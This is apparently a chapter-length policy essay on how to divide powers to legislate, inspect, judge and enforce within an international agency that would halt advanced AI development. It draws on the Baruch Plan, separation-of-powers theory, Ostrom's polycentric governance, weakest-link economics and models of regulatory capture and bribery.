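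Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and only then discuss how to check compliance. He refused to give up the veto. In his March 1947 *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council*, Gromyko argued that the Soviet Union could not count on the goodwill of the majority that would run the control body, and would not put its economy in their hands. He had reason to expect defeat in any vote, because when the commission adopted the plan on 31 December 1946, ten of its twelve members had voted in favour and only Poland had joined the Soviet Union in abstaining.

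The United States had used similar reasoning a year earlier. Wu recounts that American officials supported the veto in the UN Charter negotiations because they would not let an international council send US troops into action without US consent. In 1946 they offered to give up the veto on atomic matters, though they could expect to be in the majority.

The United States also had the only atomic bombs. It promised to dispose of them once the control system was working, but did not say at which stage. President Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign managers and inspectors while its main rival was still armed. A government or company that had imposed a halt on AI would face the same suspicion if it kept its own most powerful system while asking others to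 submit to a new agency.

The Soviet Union might have rejected a better offer too. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would never have abandoned it. A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its policies free of outside control.

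In public, however, the Soviet position moved a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases", a phrase that Wu thinks the Americans could have explored. This may have been a tactic, since Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly and needed a respectable alternative. But it suggests that a government may accept a majority vote on where inspectors go while refusing one on whether it should be punished. If a single authority holds the powers to inspect and to punish, a state that objects to either one has to reject the authority entirely or demand a veto over it, and a veto would protect the violators that worried Baruch.

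### Montesquieu's judge and Madison's rivals

The classic argument for separation comes from the French writer Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argued that a lawmaker who also executes the laws may write tyrannical ones in order to use them tyrannically. If a judge also makes the law, people's lives and liberty depend on his whims. A judge who also executes the laws has the strength of an oppressor.

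Suppose a small laboratory has 12 advanced chips, within the limit of 16, and a hostile majority on a halt agency's council wants to close it. If the council both sets the limits and judges violations, it can lower the limit to ten and find the laboratory in breach the next day. If these powers were separate, a judge could at least ask whether the owner had been given time to comply, and whoever set the limit would have to lower it for everyone without knowing how a court would apply it.

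Montesquieu did not treat inspection as a separate power. Monitoring a suspected site would normally count as executive work, as would closing it, so his argument does not require a halt to assign the two functions to different bodies. A designer who wants to separate them needs another reason, such as making it more expensive to bribe everyone who matters.

Opponents of the US Constitution argued that it mixed powers Montesquieu had wanted to keep apart, because the president could veto laws and the Senate could try impeached officials. James Madison replied in *The Federalist* 47, in 1788, that Montesquieu's own model had been Britain, where the king could reject laws and the House of Lords was the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that some overlap was acceptable, but that liberty was lost when the same person or body held the whole power of two branches.

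By this standard, the ISIA in MIRI's agency draft is a doubtful case. Its Executive Council has nearly all of the power to judge violations and, because it can change most of the limits, much of the power to set the rules. But member states have most of the power to enforce them.

In *The Federalist* 48, Madison argued that written limits would not be enough to keep each branch of government within its powers. The constitutions of Virginia and Pennsylvania separated the branches, but their legislatures had taken over executive and judicial business anyway. Madison thought the legislature was the branch to watch in a republic. During a halt, the body to watch might be the one that controlled the remote switches, or one that had kept a powerful AI system for its own use.

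Madison's remedy, in *The Federalist* 51, was to give officeholders a motive to defend their own department, so that ambition would "be made to counteract ambition." He argued that each department needed a will of its own. Its members should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of other departments, and should not depend on those departments for their pay. If an inspectorate chose the judges who heard its cases and set their salaries, it could easily win those cases.

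### Separate branches or branches that interfere

The term "separation of powers", associated with Montesquieu and Madison, covers two designs that can conflict. The British political scientist M. J. C. Vile distinguished them in *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers* (1967). In the first, which he called the pure doctrine, a government has three branches, each branch performs only one function, and nobody serves in more than one branch. Vile noted that few people have held this view in its extreme form, and even fewer governments have practised it. The second design, checks and balances, gives each branch some power over the others and so lets it interfere in their work.

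Under a pure separation, the court could not tell the inspectors at the cold store to reopen a file, and no other institution could restrain the enforcing states if they attacked without waiting for a ruling. Under checks and balances, inspectors might need the court's approval before entering a site, and a conference of member states might be able to dismiss the chief inspector or suspend an attack.

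These checks address the weakness Madison saw in Virginia and Pennsylvania, but each also creates a chance to obstruct. If the court must approve the entry, a captured court can protect the owner by refusing. Veto player theorists would expect stronger checks to make the status quo harder to change, which would favour an owner whose servers were already running.

### Waldron: one step at a time

The arguments so far have been about how much power to put in one place. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks that separation has a further purpose, and that Montesquieu asserted it more than he explained it. *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice?* (2013) distinguishes the separation of powers from the dispersal of power and from checks and balances. Waldron argues that a government under the rule of law should make a general rule, give people a chance to learn and follow it, and hear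 anyone accused of breaking it before using force. Each step is a different kind of work. A legislator should think about everybody the rule will affect, whereas a judge should attend to one person and one set of facts. If one official does all of it at once, some of this work will probably not get done.

Separating the steps of enforcement is different from spreading power among several agencies. Suppose that two agencies could each declare the cold store dangerous, find its owner guilty and shut it down on the same afternoon. Power would be less concentrated than under one agency, but the owner would get no more of a hearing. Conversely, a single authority could go through every step in order, with different staff for each. Waldron's argument therefore allows internal separation more readily than Montesquieu's does, provided that the agency's judges do not take instructions from its inspectors.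 Many national regulators already both bring and judge cases, and opinions differ on whether their judges are independent.

A hearing next week would be too late to stop a training run that will finish tonight. National legal systems partly solve this problem by letting the police arrest a suspect before the trial. The arrest is temporary, and a judge soon reviews it. A power cut at the cold store could work in the same way, with a hearing a few days later and compensation if the owner was innocent. A missile strike could not, because a judge could not later reverse the destruction of the building or any deaths inside it. On Waldron's reasoning, the power cut is much easier to defend than the strike.

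### Organisations built to cooperate

None of these writers was designing an international organisation, and Jan Klabbers, a specialist in the law of such organisations, doubts that their ideas fit one. A state has no particular job to do. As Klabbers (2023) writes in *Of Cheques and Balances*: "The function of Canada is mostly to be, well, Canada." But governments create an organisation for a purpose, such as delivering the post across borders, and expect all its organs to work together towards it. The assembly of members sets up a smaller executive to do what the assembly cannot do itself, and is not expected to restrain that executive. Few organisations have a court that can strike down their decisions.

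This culture could be a particular problem for a halt. Klabbers points out that when a state puts one goal above all others, usually national security, its institutions unite behind that goal and typically suspend their controls on one another. A halt agency would have one overriding goal from the start, and its staff would believe that failure could kill everyone. An internal judge who released a suspect for lack of evidence might look disloyal.

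The agency would also be powerful, and few outsiders could control it. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts. Klabbers retells a story about the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, who is said to have held back food aid from Ethiopia for almost three weeks during the 1984 famine because he disliked one of the country's diplomats. Whether or not the story is true, few institutions could have stopped him. Klabbers accepts that separating powers becomes more desirable as organisations gain independence from their members, but he thinks it is unlikely to happen.

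Money is one of his reasons. In 2021 the World Health Organization had a budget of about $7.5 billion. Less than $1 billion came from compulsory membership fees and almost $6 billion from voluntary donations for specified purposes. These donors can decide what gets done without winning a vote in any governing body. Even if a halt's inspectorate and court were completely separate, one rich government could weaken both by paying for the inspections it liked.

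*The United Nations Through a Separation of Powers Lens* (2026), a handbook chapter, takes a more hopeful view. It argues that the UN Charter, without mentioning the separation of powers, set up organs that broadly resemble an executive, a legislature and a judiciary. Following Waldron, it treats their separation as a protection for the rule of law. It traces three periods in which organs lost authority, gained it or overstepped it, and finds that the resulting disputes resemble those inside states. The separation of powers can therefore help an observer identify which organ has started doing another's work, even if the Charter offers no remedy.

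The legal record gives some support to each view. In 1950 the International Court of Justice held that the General Assembly could not admit a new member unless the Security Council had recommended it, so neither organ could take over the other's part in the decision. Four years later the court held that the General Assembly was bound by the rulings of a staff tribunal it had created. A council of governments can therefore be bound by a judge it sets up, which helps the case for a separate adjudicator for a halt.

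But the same court has been much more cautious about security. In 1992 Libya asked it for protection from the United States and Britain, which wanted two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The Security Council had demanded that Libya cooperate. The court said that obligations under the UN Charter appeared to prevail and, as Klabbers notes, did not review the Council's decision further. An order to close a data centre would be much closer to this case than to a dispute over staff pay.

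### Scelle: governments with two jobs

Even organisations with routine tasks borrow staff from their members. The World Customs Organization has no customs officers of its own, and some of the inspectors the IAEA sends abroad may be officials of its member states. Klabbers concludes that members are, in an important sense, organs of the organisation as well as its creators.

In the 1930s, the French jurist Georges Scelle argued that every legal order needs someone to make law, someone to judge and someone to enforce. The international order has hardly any institutions of its own for these tasks, so national officials do them alongside their national duties. A foreign minister who signs a treaty acts for one country and also helps to legislate for several. A navy that stops a pirate ship enforces international law and also protects its own country's trade. Scelle called this *dédoublement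 fonctionnel*, which the Italian lawyer Antonio Cassese translated as "role splitting".

In Scelle's terms, a state that cut off the cold store's electricity after a ruling would be acting for the world as a bailiff acts for a court. This role splitting looks almost unavoidable, because an international court or inspectorate will have to rely on governments to enforce its decisions. But the officials who carry out those decisions still answer to their own government, which may enforce a ruling eagerly against a rival and be less willing to act against an ally. Scelle knew this and regarded role splitting as a substitute for proper international institutions.

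Role splitting can also undo a separation that looks clear in a treaty. As a member of the council, the United States might vote to condemn the cold store's owner, and then send its own forces to destroy the building. One institution would have judged and another enforced, but the same president may have ordered both the vote and the attack. Vile's pure doctrine would forbid this, because it requires different people as well as different institutions. A treaty could approximate that rule by barring a government from enforcing any judgment it had voted for, but so few countries can enforce a halt that this might leave none to do it.

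### No common voters

The most serious objection to applying Madison's scheme internationally is that his branches depended on a shared public and constitution, which the world does not have. Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government and described rival departments as extra precautions. Members of Congress and the president answered, directly or indirectly, to the same public, under a constitution they all accepted. When they clashed, an election or an amendment could eventually settle the matter.

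Delegates to an international body answer to their own governments, which can recall them. Their careers are usually at home, so they have little reason to defend the inspectorate against the court, or the court against the council. If American and Chinese officials worked in all three, the main conflict would be between the two countries, and separating the institutions would only repeat it inside each one.

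One reply is that ambitious states can check each other, as Madison expected ambitious officeholders to do. The United States and China would each watch for cheating by the other, even without a shared constitution. Theorists of polycentric governance study how independent centres of decision can restrain one another in roughly this way. But rivalry protects the public only when the rivals want different things, and it gives each a motive to invent charges against the other.

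Madison himself provides a better reply in the case of judges. He did not want the people to elect them, and thought permanent tenure would soon destroy their sense of dependence on whoever had appointed them. International judges and senior inspectors could have the same security through a single long term, a guaranteed salary and a ban on later government jobs. These rules would remove the easiest ways for a government to reward or punish a decision, though they would not remove a judge's loyalty to their home country.

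Waldron's argument depends even less on the conditions Madison assumed. The owner of the cold store benefits from a published rule and a hearing whether or not the judge and the inspectors share an electorate. But the judge and the inspectors do need a treaty that specifies whose decision counts at each step, and enough governments willing to wait for that decision.

The objection is still strongest when applied to the enforcers. No salary or term of office will make a nuclear-armed government independent of its own interests, and no court can jail its leaders for ignoring a ruling. Hobbes would say that the court is useless without the power to enforce its rulings. A defender of separation can answer that the ruling still matters to other governments, which have to decide whether to join an attack, impose sanctions or treat the attacker as the violator. It will matter more if those governments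 consider the court fair and would lose little by agreeing with it.

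## What does polycentric governance offer a halt?

In polycentric governance, several formally independent centres of decision take account of one another under shared rules. They can have the same job, whereas Madison gave rival institutions different ones. At the cold store, a national regulator, a regional agency and a foreign government might all watch the building, and any of them could open a case. This is parallel authority in which each centre must also adjust to what the others do.

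*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) combines the two ideas for AI in general, with many centres of governance and checks between them. But most of the evidence on polycentric governance comes from local matters, such as suburban policing and irrigation.

### One city, many governments

Around 1960, American reformers complained that metropolitan areas had too many cities, counties and special districts, and wanted one government for each region. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren called this ideal "Gargantua" in a 1961 essay, reprinted in Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991). They argued that many small governments could work as a coherent system if they competed, made contracts with one another or had a way to settle disputes. They added that researchers had to find out case by case whether a particular set of governments did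 this, or was even independent in practice.

They accepted that Gargantua suited some jobs, because a government cannot control a problem that extends beyond its borders. Pasadena, near Los Angeles, had severe smog but covered only a small part of the area where the smog formed. Counties set up pollution control districts, but these were also too small, and California's state government took on a growing role. By the same test, a halt would have to cover every place where someone could build superintelligence. A regional agency could do nothing about the cold store if it stood just outside the agency's territory.

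The essay also distinguished deciding what service the public should have from producing it. From 1954, Lakewood and other new cities in Los Angeles County could buy policing from the county, which offered a patrol car on continuous duty, with support, at a set price. A halt authority could likewise decide which sites needed inspection and hire several inspectorates to visit them. But such contracts depend on measuring results, and the essay acknowledged that policing was much harder to measure than rubbish collection. If an inspectorate reports no hidden data centres, it may have been careless or there may be none to find. The authority could test the inspectorate by hiding a few decoy clusters.

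Southern California's water suppliers formed a polycentric system, but they pumped from the same underground basins and took their disputes to the same state courts. The courts' rulings came to set many of the region's basic water policies. A halt with rival inspectorates and a single court would follow the same pattern.

### Which police work suited small departments?

By the early 1970s, national commissions wanted fewer and larger police departments. One proposal would have cut the number of agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90%. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) pointed out that none of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence.

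Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Vincent Ostrom's wife, collected evidence on how large and small police departments compare. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, she and Whitaker studied policing for black residents by comparing one big-city department with two neighbourhood-sized ones that served similar areas. She and other colleagues ran similar studies in Indianapolis and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated them in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), Ostrom reported that nobody had found a large centralised department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods on multiple measures.

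In the broader 1976 study, Ostrom and colleagues sampled 80 metropolitan areas, each with fewer than 1.5 million people, and found 1,454 agencies that did patrol, traffic or detective work. Departments with ten or fewer officers assigned almost all of them to patrol, while those with more than 150 assigned 56% on average. At 10 pm, a typical department of 5 to 20 officers had between a fifth and a quarter of them on the street, compared with an eighth in a typical large department.

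Laboratory work was more concentrated. Only 83 crime laboratories served all 80 areas, and only 8% of the agencies analysed their own evidence. Most agencies also sent their recruits elsewhere for training. Ostrom later reported that policing was more efficient in areas where many departments did the street work and a few specialists ran the laboratories and radio systems.

Enforcing a halt involves both patrol and laboratory work. Noticing that a cold store gets few deliveries but has a very large electricity bill is closer to patrol, and a local office may do it better than a distant headquarters. Examining seized chips to work out what they computed is closer to laboratory work. It needs expensive equipment and rare skills, so one or two shared laboratories would make more sense than fifty.

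The study measured effort better than results. In *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), Ostrom and the same co-authors reported that the smallest of these departments had one officer on the street for fewer than 2,400 residents, against more than 4,200 in the largest, but added that this did not show that small departments protected people better. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that later research suggests community policing has been generally ineffective, and attributes this to strategic behaviour among federal, state and local police. Local monitors of a halt would have to work alongside national governments with far more money and power.

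A bigger problem with using these studies to support overlapping monitors is that Ostrom and colleagues found very little real duplication, because agencies that shared an area usually divided it up. Some town police patrolled from 8 am to midnight, and the county sheriff took over for the night. State police covered the freeways. The studies therefore support having many small monitors, each with its own territory, but they don't show whether three agencies watching the same cold store would do better than one.

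### Fishers, farmers and first offences

Elinor Ostrom is best known for her work on commons, which are resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, that many people share and anyone sharing them can overuse. Economists had often assumed that users would ruin a commons unless a government or a private owner took charge. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and found comparable evidence on 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Farmers ran 25 of the irrigation systems, and 18 of these performed well, a higher share than among government-run systems.

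Ostrom hoped to identify the rules behind the successes, but they varied too much. One fishery might assign fishing spots by lottery and another by residence. So she looked for broader features that long-lived systems shared and failed ones lacked, and called them design principles. Successful systems had clear boundaries, let most users help make the rules, and settled disputes quickly and cheaply. Their monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started very low and rose if someone kept breaking the rules. Ostrom describes a later review of more than 100 studies, which found that two thirds of them supported the principles.

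Accountable monitors work in a fishery because anyone who cheats takes fish from the others, which gives them a reason to watch. Governments that feared a rival's secret AI project would have the same reason to watch each other, and MIRI's coalition draft relies on this by letting the United States and China verify compliance separately. Companies have less reason to watch each other. A cloud provider loses little in the short run when another provider hides a cluster, and might itself welcome a customer who wanted to train a model in secret. An inspector who answered only to the industry would therefore lack the fishers' motive. The monitors at the cold store should answer to governments that a violation would threaten, including some that have no stake in the building.

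Low penalties for a first offence are harder to apply to a halt. They make sense when a farmer takes water out of turn, because the mistake may be honest and the water will flow again next week. But a halt may fail at the first offence if that offence is a project that succeeds in building superintelligence, so the penalty would have to depend on the danger as well as the offender's record. A laboratory with 17 advanced chips, one over the limit in MIRI's drafts, could get a warning, while the 20,000 in the cold store would justify cutting the power at once.

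Gradual responses would matter more between governments. Game theorists often explained cooperation with a "grim trigger", a strategy in which everyone permanently stops cooperating after one breach. Ostrom and her colleagues found no group of users that behaved this way. If the United States responded to the cold store by restarting its own AI development, one violation would end the halt. Seizing the servers and demanding more inspections would give the host country a chance to stay in the halt.

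### The lowest dyke

Users of a commons such as a fishery can tolerate a little cheating because the fish stock depends roughly on the total catch. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different kind of problem, in which landowners on a round island each build a dyke along one stretch of the coast. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so if *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the owners' efforts, the island's protection depends on min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

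Scott Barrett, another economist, applied the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting greenhouse gases depends on total effort, since a tonne saved in Brazil counts as much as a tonne saved in Japan. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest contributor, because the disease could have spread again from the last country where it survived, which in 1977 was Somalia.

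A halt is mostly a weakest-link problem, because one successful project anywhere would defeat it. Suppose 50 countries could each host such a project, and each has a 99% chance of preventing one. If these chances are independent, the probability that no project succeeds is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each country's chance is 95%, the probability falls to about 8%.

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because enforcement matters more in some countries than in others. A country with no advanced chips can have terrible inspectors and still pose little danger until someone smuggles chips in. Total effort also matters somewhat, since each country that tracks its chips reduces the supply available to a violator elsewhere. But the calculation does show why good enforcement on average isn't very reassuring.

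It also changes the value of local experiment, one of the main attractions of polycentric governance. If a city tries a cheap rubbish contractor and the streets fill with bags, its neighbours can learn from the mistake without suffering from it. But a country that tries a training limit ten times higher than everyone else's exposes the whole world to the risk. Elinor Ostrom argued that residents' freedom to move to a better-run city helps discipline local governments. AI companies would have the same freedom, and many would use it to find the loosest limit.

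Governments could experiment more safely if every country had to meet a common minimum. They could try stricter limits, larger rewards for informants or new ways of detecting hidden chips, and copy whatever worked. Someone would still have to set the minimum and make countries keep to it. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren reached a similar conclusion about air pollution in the 1961 essay. They expected each town to excuse its inaction by pointing to the others, because no town wanted to pay for pollution controls that its competitors avoided. They accepted that a wider authority might need sanctions where towns could not agree on who should pay.

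In weakest-link problems, strong countries gain by helping weak ones. Rich governments helped pay for smallpox vaccination in poor countries because it protected their own people, and they could pay for inspectors for the same reason. But while none of Hirshleifer's landowners wanted a flood, a government that secretly builds advanced AI may expect to gain from it, and more money for inspectors would not remove that temptation. Barrett classed nuclear test bans separately, as "mutual restraint", for a similar reason.

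### Three monitors and one cold store

Overlapping monitors can strengthen a weak link. Suppose three monitors watch the cold store, each has a 60% chance of detecting a real violation, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 93.6%. A single monitor with a 90% chance of detection would do slightly worse.

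False alarms accumulate the same way. If each of three monitors wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, the chance that at least one flags a given innocent site is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 10,000 large buildings with 50 hidden projects, under different rules for opening a case.

| Who must flag a site | Violators flagged (of 50) | Innocent sites flagged (of 9,950) | Chance that a flagged site is a violator |
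|---|---|---|---|
| A single monitor, working alone | 30 | about 500 | 6% |
| Any one of three | 47 | about 1,420 | 3% |
| At least two of three | 32 | about 70 | 31% |
| All three | 11 | about 1 | 90% |

Letting any monitor open a case catches 17 more violators than a single monitor would, but it also raises more than 900 additional false alarms. MIRI's agency draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year, so if all the buildings were in one country, inspectors would need over 70 years to visit every flagged site. Requiring two monitors to agree catches slightly more violators than a single monitor does and raises about a seventh as many false alarms.

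Harsher measures need stronger proof, so a designer could use a different rule at each stage. One monitor could be enough to demand electricity records, an inspection could require two monitors, and a power cut could require evidence from inside the building.

All these figures assume that the monitors miss violators independently of one another. Suppose that 30% of violators run their servers on hidden generators, and that all three monitors rely on records from the electricity grid, so none of them finds these violators. Each monitor can still catch 60% of all violators if it catches six out of seven of the rest, but together the three will catch only about 70%, and a fourth or fifth monitor using the same records would add almost nothing. Monitors that used different evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images and informants, would be less likely to miss the same violators.

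Overlap can also make inspectors less careful, because each knows that two other teams are looking. But each monitor's detection rate would have to drop from 60% to about 26% before the three together did no better than one careful monitor.

### Six considerations for AI

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) made the first systematic comparison of centralised and decentralised institutions for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They considered uses of AI ranging from driverless cars to autonomous weapons, and drew evidence from the history of treaties on trade, the environment and other subjects. They weighed six considerations: political power, efficiency and participation, slowness and brittleness, breadth against depth, forum shopping, and policy coordination.

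A central body tends to have more political power than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Environmental policy had no comparable body. For decades, the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and no institution had the authority to settle the conflict with climate policy. A halt could face a similar conflict if a development bank funded data centres that the halt's inspectors wanted to close.

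A single body would also be more efficient. It needs only one secretariat and one set of meetings, which makes it easier for poorer countries and campaign groups to take part. Several bodies would have to compete for the few machine learning experts willing to work for them.

Slow negotiation is an argument against centralisation. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. If states took that long to agree on who should take over the powers to enforce a halt, the first enforcer would keep them for more than seven years.

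Cihon and colleagues also worried that a central body would be brittle. It might adapt badly to new technology or be easier to lobby, and its failure would affect everything it controlled. They thought a decentralised system would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once. That is true when three monitors watch the same building, but if each watches a different country, one failure may be enough to let a project through. A designer who wants the protection of several centres therefore has to make their territories overlap, which the American police departments mostly avoided.

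The trade-off between breadth and depth may be the hardest of the six for a halt. Treaties seldom have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A climate agreement that leaves out some countries can still reduce emissions, but a halt needs strict rules and every country where a forbidden project could succeed. Starting with the few countries that have most of the chips, and cutting off the supply to the rest, may be the only practical way to get enough breadth and depth.

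The evidence on coordination was mixed. Scattered bodies sometimes organise themselves, as when a collection of trade agreements merged into the WTO, but that merger took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the details of a central body mattered more than centralisation, and warned that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching existing institutions for conflicts and gaps before deciding whether to centralise.

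A halt is a better candidate for centralisation than AI policy as a whole. They thought a well-designed central body could work for a coherent set of issues, and gave large-scale computing hardware as a possible example. A limit on training computation is about as coherent as an AI rule can be, and two competing limits would be worse than one. This is a stronger argument for having a single body set the limit than for having a single body inspect compliance.

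### Regime complexes and forum shopping

In political science, a regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions with no overall hierarchy. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence. Within a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded. The paper defends a regime complex on the grounds that AI raises many different problems, that each may need different members, and that governments can make progress through informal agreements while treaties are out of reach.

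These reasons apply less well to a halt, because a halt has one central problem and a declaration of principles will not get an inspector into the cold store. The paper also acknowledges that a system with nobody in charge can leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments to account.

Another of its concerns is forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to give you what you want. In the 1980s and 1990s, rich countries wanted stronger international protection for patents and copyright. They moved the issue from a UN trade body where developing countries had influence to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most of the successful moves of this kind. But weaker parties can switch forums too. When talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, campaigners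 and sympathetic governments took the issue elsewhere and got a treaty banning the mines.

At the cold store, the effect would depend on who chose the inspectorate. A host government accused by one inspectorate might invite a friendlier one, receive a certificate that the building contained only frozen fish, and declare the matter closed. A worried neighbour might go from one inspectorate to the next until it found one willing to look. Letting any recognised inspectorate open a case, but none close a case that another had opened, could block the first tactic and allow the second. The neighbour could misuse this rule to harass a competitor, so repeated false accusations would have to carry a penalty.

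Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 comparison, returned to the subject in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He examines how AI changes society and disrupts law and governance, and how overlapping institutions affect one another. He recommends no single design, but sees some value in letting small, informal groups of like-minded countries settle norms first, even if this divides the system further.

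In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) admired the book's range but thought it neglected power. He counted more than 400 uses of the word "we" and no mention of an architect. He argued that institutional design cannot be separated from who is able to build institutions and who would want to. A few companies decide what AI to develop, how fast and with what safeguards. Governments still control markets and supplies of chips, but their policies can change. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips.

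A halt might partly escape this criticism, because the first enforcer would have the power to build institutions and a reason to do it. But the enforcer would also decide which centres existed and what information they received. For example, it might create three nominally independent monitors but supply all of them with their chip records and satellite images. If it left its own data centres out of what it supplied, all three monitors would miss them.

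## Is divided authority harder to capture?

Nominally independent bodies protect a halt only if nobody can control enough of them to get their own way. The number needed depends on the goal. A company that wants a rival's lawful data centre closed has to control every body whose agreement the closure requires, but it may have to control only one to get its own violation ignored.

### Three bodies and two kinds of captor

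Suppose that an inspectorate, a court and an enforcement office share authority over the cold store, and that they can cut its power only if all three act. A captor has a probability *p* of gaining control of each body. Assume for now that the captures are independent, so that controlling the inspectorate makes it no easier to control the court.

If each of *n* bodies has the same independent probability *p* of being captured, the probability of capture to abuse is *pⁿ*, because it requires all of them. With three bodies and a *p* of 0.1, that is 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%. Capture to permit requires only one body, because the inspectors can lose the file, the court can acquit the owner, or the enforcement office can fail to act. Its probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%. A single authority with the same *p* would give either captor a 10% chance, so dividing the work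 among three bodies makes capture to abuse a hundred times less likely and capture to permit nearly three times as likely.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often outsiders capture bodies like these. They also depend on an honest court always recognising a false charge. If the judges trusted the inspectors' file, and the enforcement office trusted the judges, an outsider who controlled only the inspectors could close an innocent site, and the chance of abuse would return to 10%.

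Even on the favourable assumption, dividing authority isn't clearly better. It lowers the chance of an abusive shutdown by 9.9 percentage points but raises the chance of a permitted violation by 17.1 points. If both kinds of captor are equally common, division reduces the expected harm only if an abusive shutdown does more than about 1.7 times as much damage as a permitted violation. Someone who thinks one hidden project could kill everybody will doubt that abuse is that much worse, though someone who expects a government to use the halt to disable its rivals' computers permanently may disagree.

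Now drop the assumption of independence. Let there be a 5% chance that a shared cause delivers all three bodies to the captor at once, and keep each body's overall risk at 10%. If *q* is the risk to each body when the shared cause is absent, then

0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.1, so *q* ≈ 0.0526.

The chance of capture to abuse becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.050, and the chance of capture to permit becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.9474³) ≈ 0.192. Capture to abuse is now 50 times as likely as with independent bodies, although each body is as likely to be captured as before. Capture to permit is somewhat less likely because captures now tend to happen together, so fewer cases involve only one captured body.

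Almost all the remaining risk of abuse comes from the shared cause, so adding bodies barely reduces that risk. With ten bodies, it would still be 5%, and the chance of permission would rise to about 45%. A designer who fears abuse would do better to look for what the existing bodies have in common.

However closely the captures are linked, a captor's chance of controlling all three bodies can't be higher than its chance of controlling the inspectorate, and its chance of controlling at least one can't be lower. So if each body is as easy to capture as a single authority, dividing the functions can only lower the risk of abuse and raise the risk of permission, if it changes them at all. If the captures were independent, each body would need a capture risk of about 3.5% to match the single authority's 10% risk of permission. The case for division as a defence against bribery depends on whether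 smaller, more specialised bodies are that much harder to bribe.

### The price of silence

Economists have given one reason to think divided authority is harder to capture. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled self-interested regulators who would take bribes to stay silent. They found that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can reduce each one's freedom to make corrupt deals. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, explain that separated regulators know different things about the firm, so each is unsure how much the firm has to hide. This makes it harder to agree on a bribe.

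Suppose secrecy is worth $100 million to the cold store's owner if the owner is training a forbidden model, but $20 million if the owner is only dodging taxes. An inspector who has seen all the evidence knows which is true and can demand almost $100 million from a model-builder. An inspector who has seen only the electricity bills can't tell, and can demand at most $20 million if the price has to be one that either kind of owner would pay. To keep an inspector honest, an employer has to make honesty worth more than the bribe, which is easier when the bribe is at most $20 million.

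Laffont and Martimort's result depends on the regulators being cautious enough to make only offers that the firm would accept whatever its secret. A bolder inspector might demand $80 million and risk a refusal from the tax dodger. The result also requires that the inspectors not share information, because three inspectors who pool their notes can price a bribe as well as one.

Hiriart and colleagues built a different model, in which a firm can either pay for safety or save the money and risk an accident. One monitor may inspect the firm beforehand, and another may investigate after an accident. They assume that the cost of hiding a bribe rises faster than the size of the bribe. Suppose that hiding a $10 million bribe costs another $10 million, hiding a $5 million bribe costs only $2.5 million, and the chance of an accident is 50%. Paying $5 million whether or not there is an accident costs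 the same on average as paying $10 million in only one of the two cases, but it halves the average cost of concealment. If one monitor does both jobs, the firm can spread its bribes this way. If the monitors are separate, the second may discover a bribe to the first, so the firm can safely bribe the first only when no investigation follows.

Hiriart and colleagues pointed to Canada, where the Department of Transport once set aviation safety rules, licensed crews, operated airports and also investigated crashes. The government moved the investigations to a new Canadian Aviation Safety Board after concern grew about the department's independence from the industry. They were similarly doubtful when the US Department of Energy merged an office that wrote safety policy for its nuclear sites with one that oversaw safety there.

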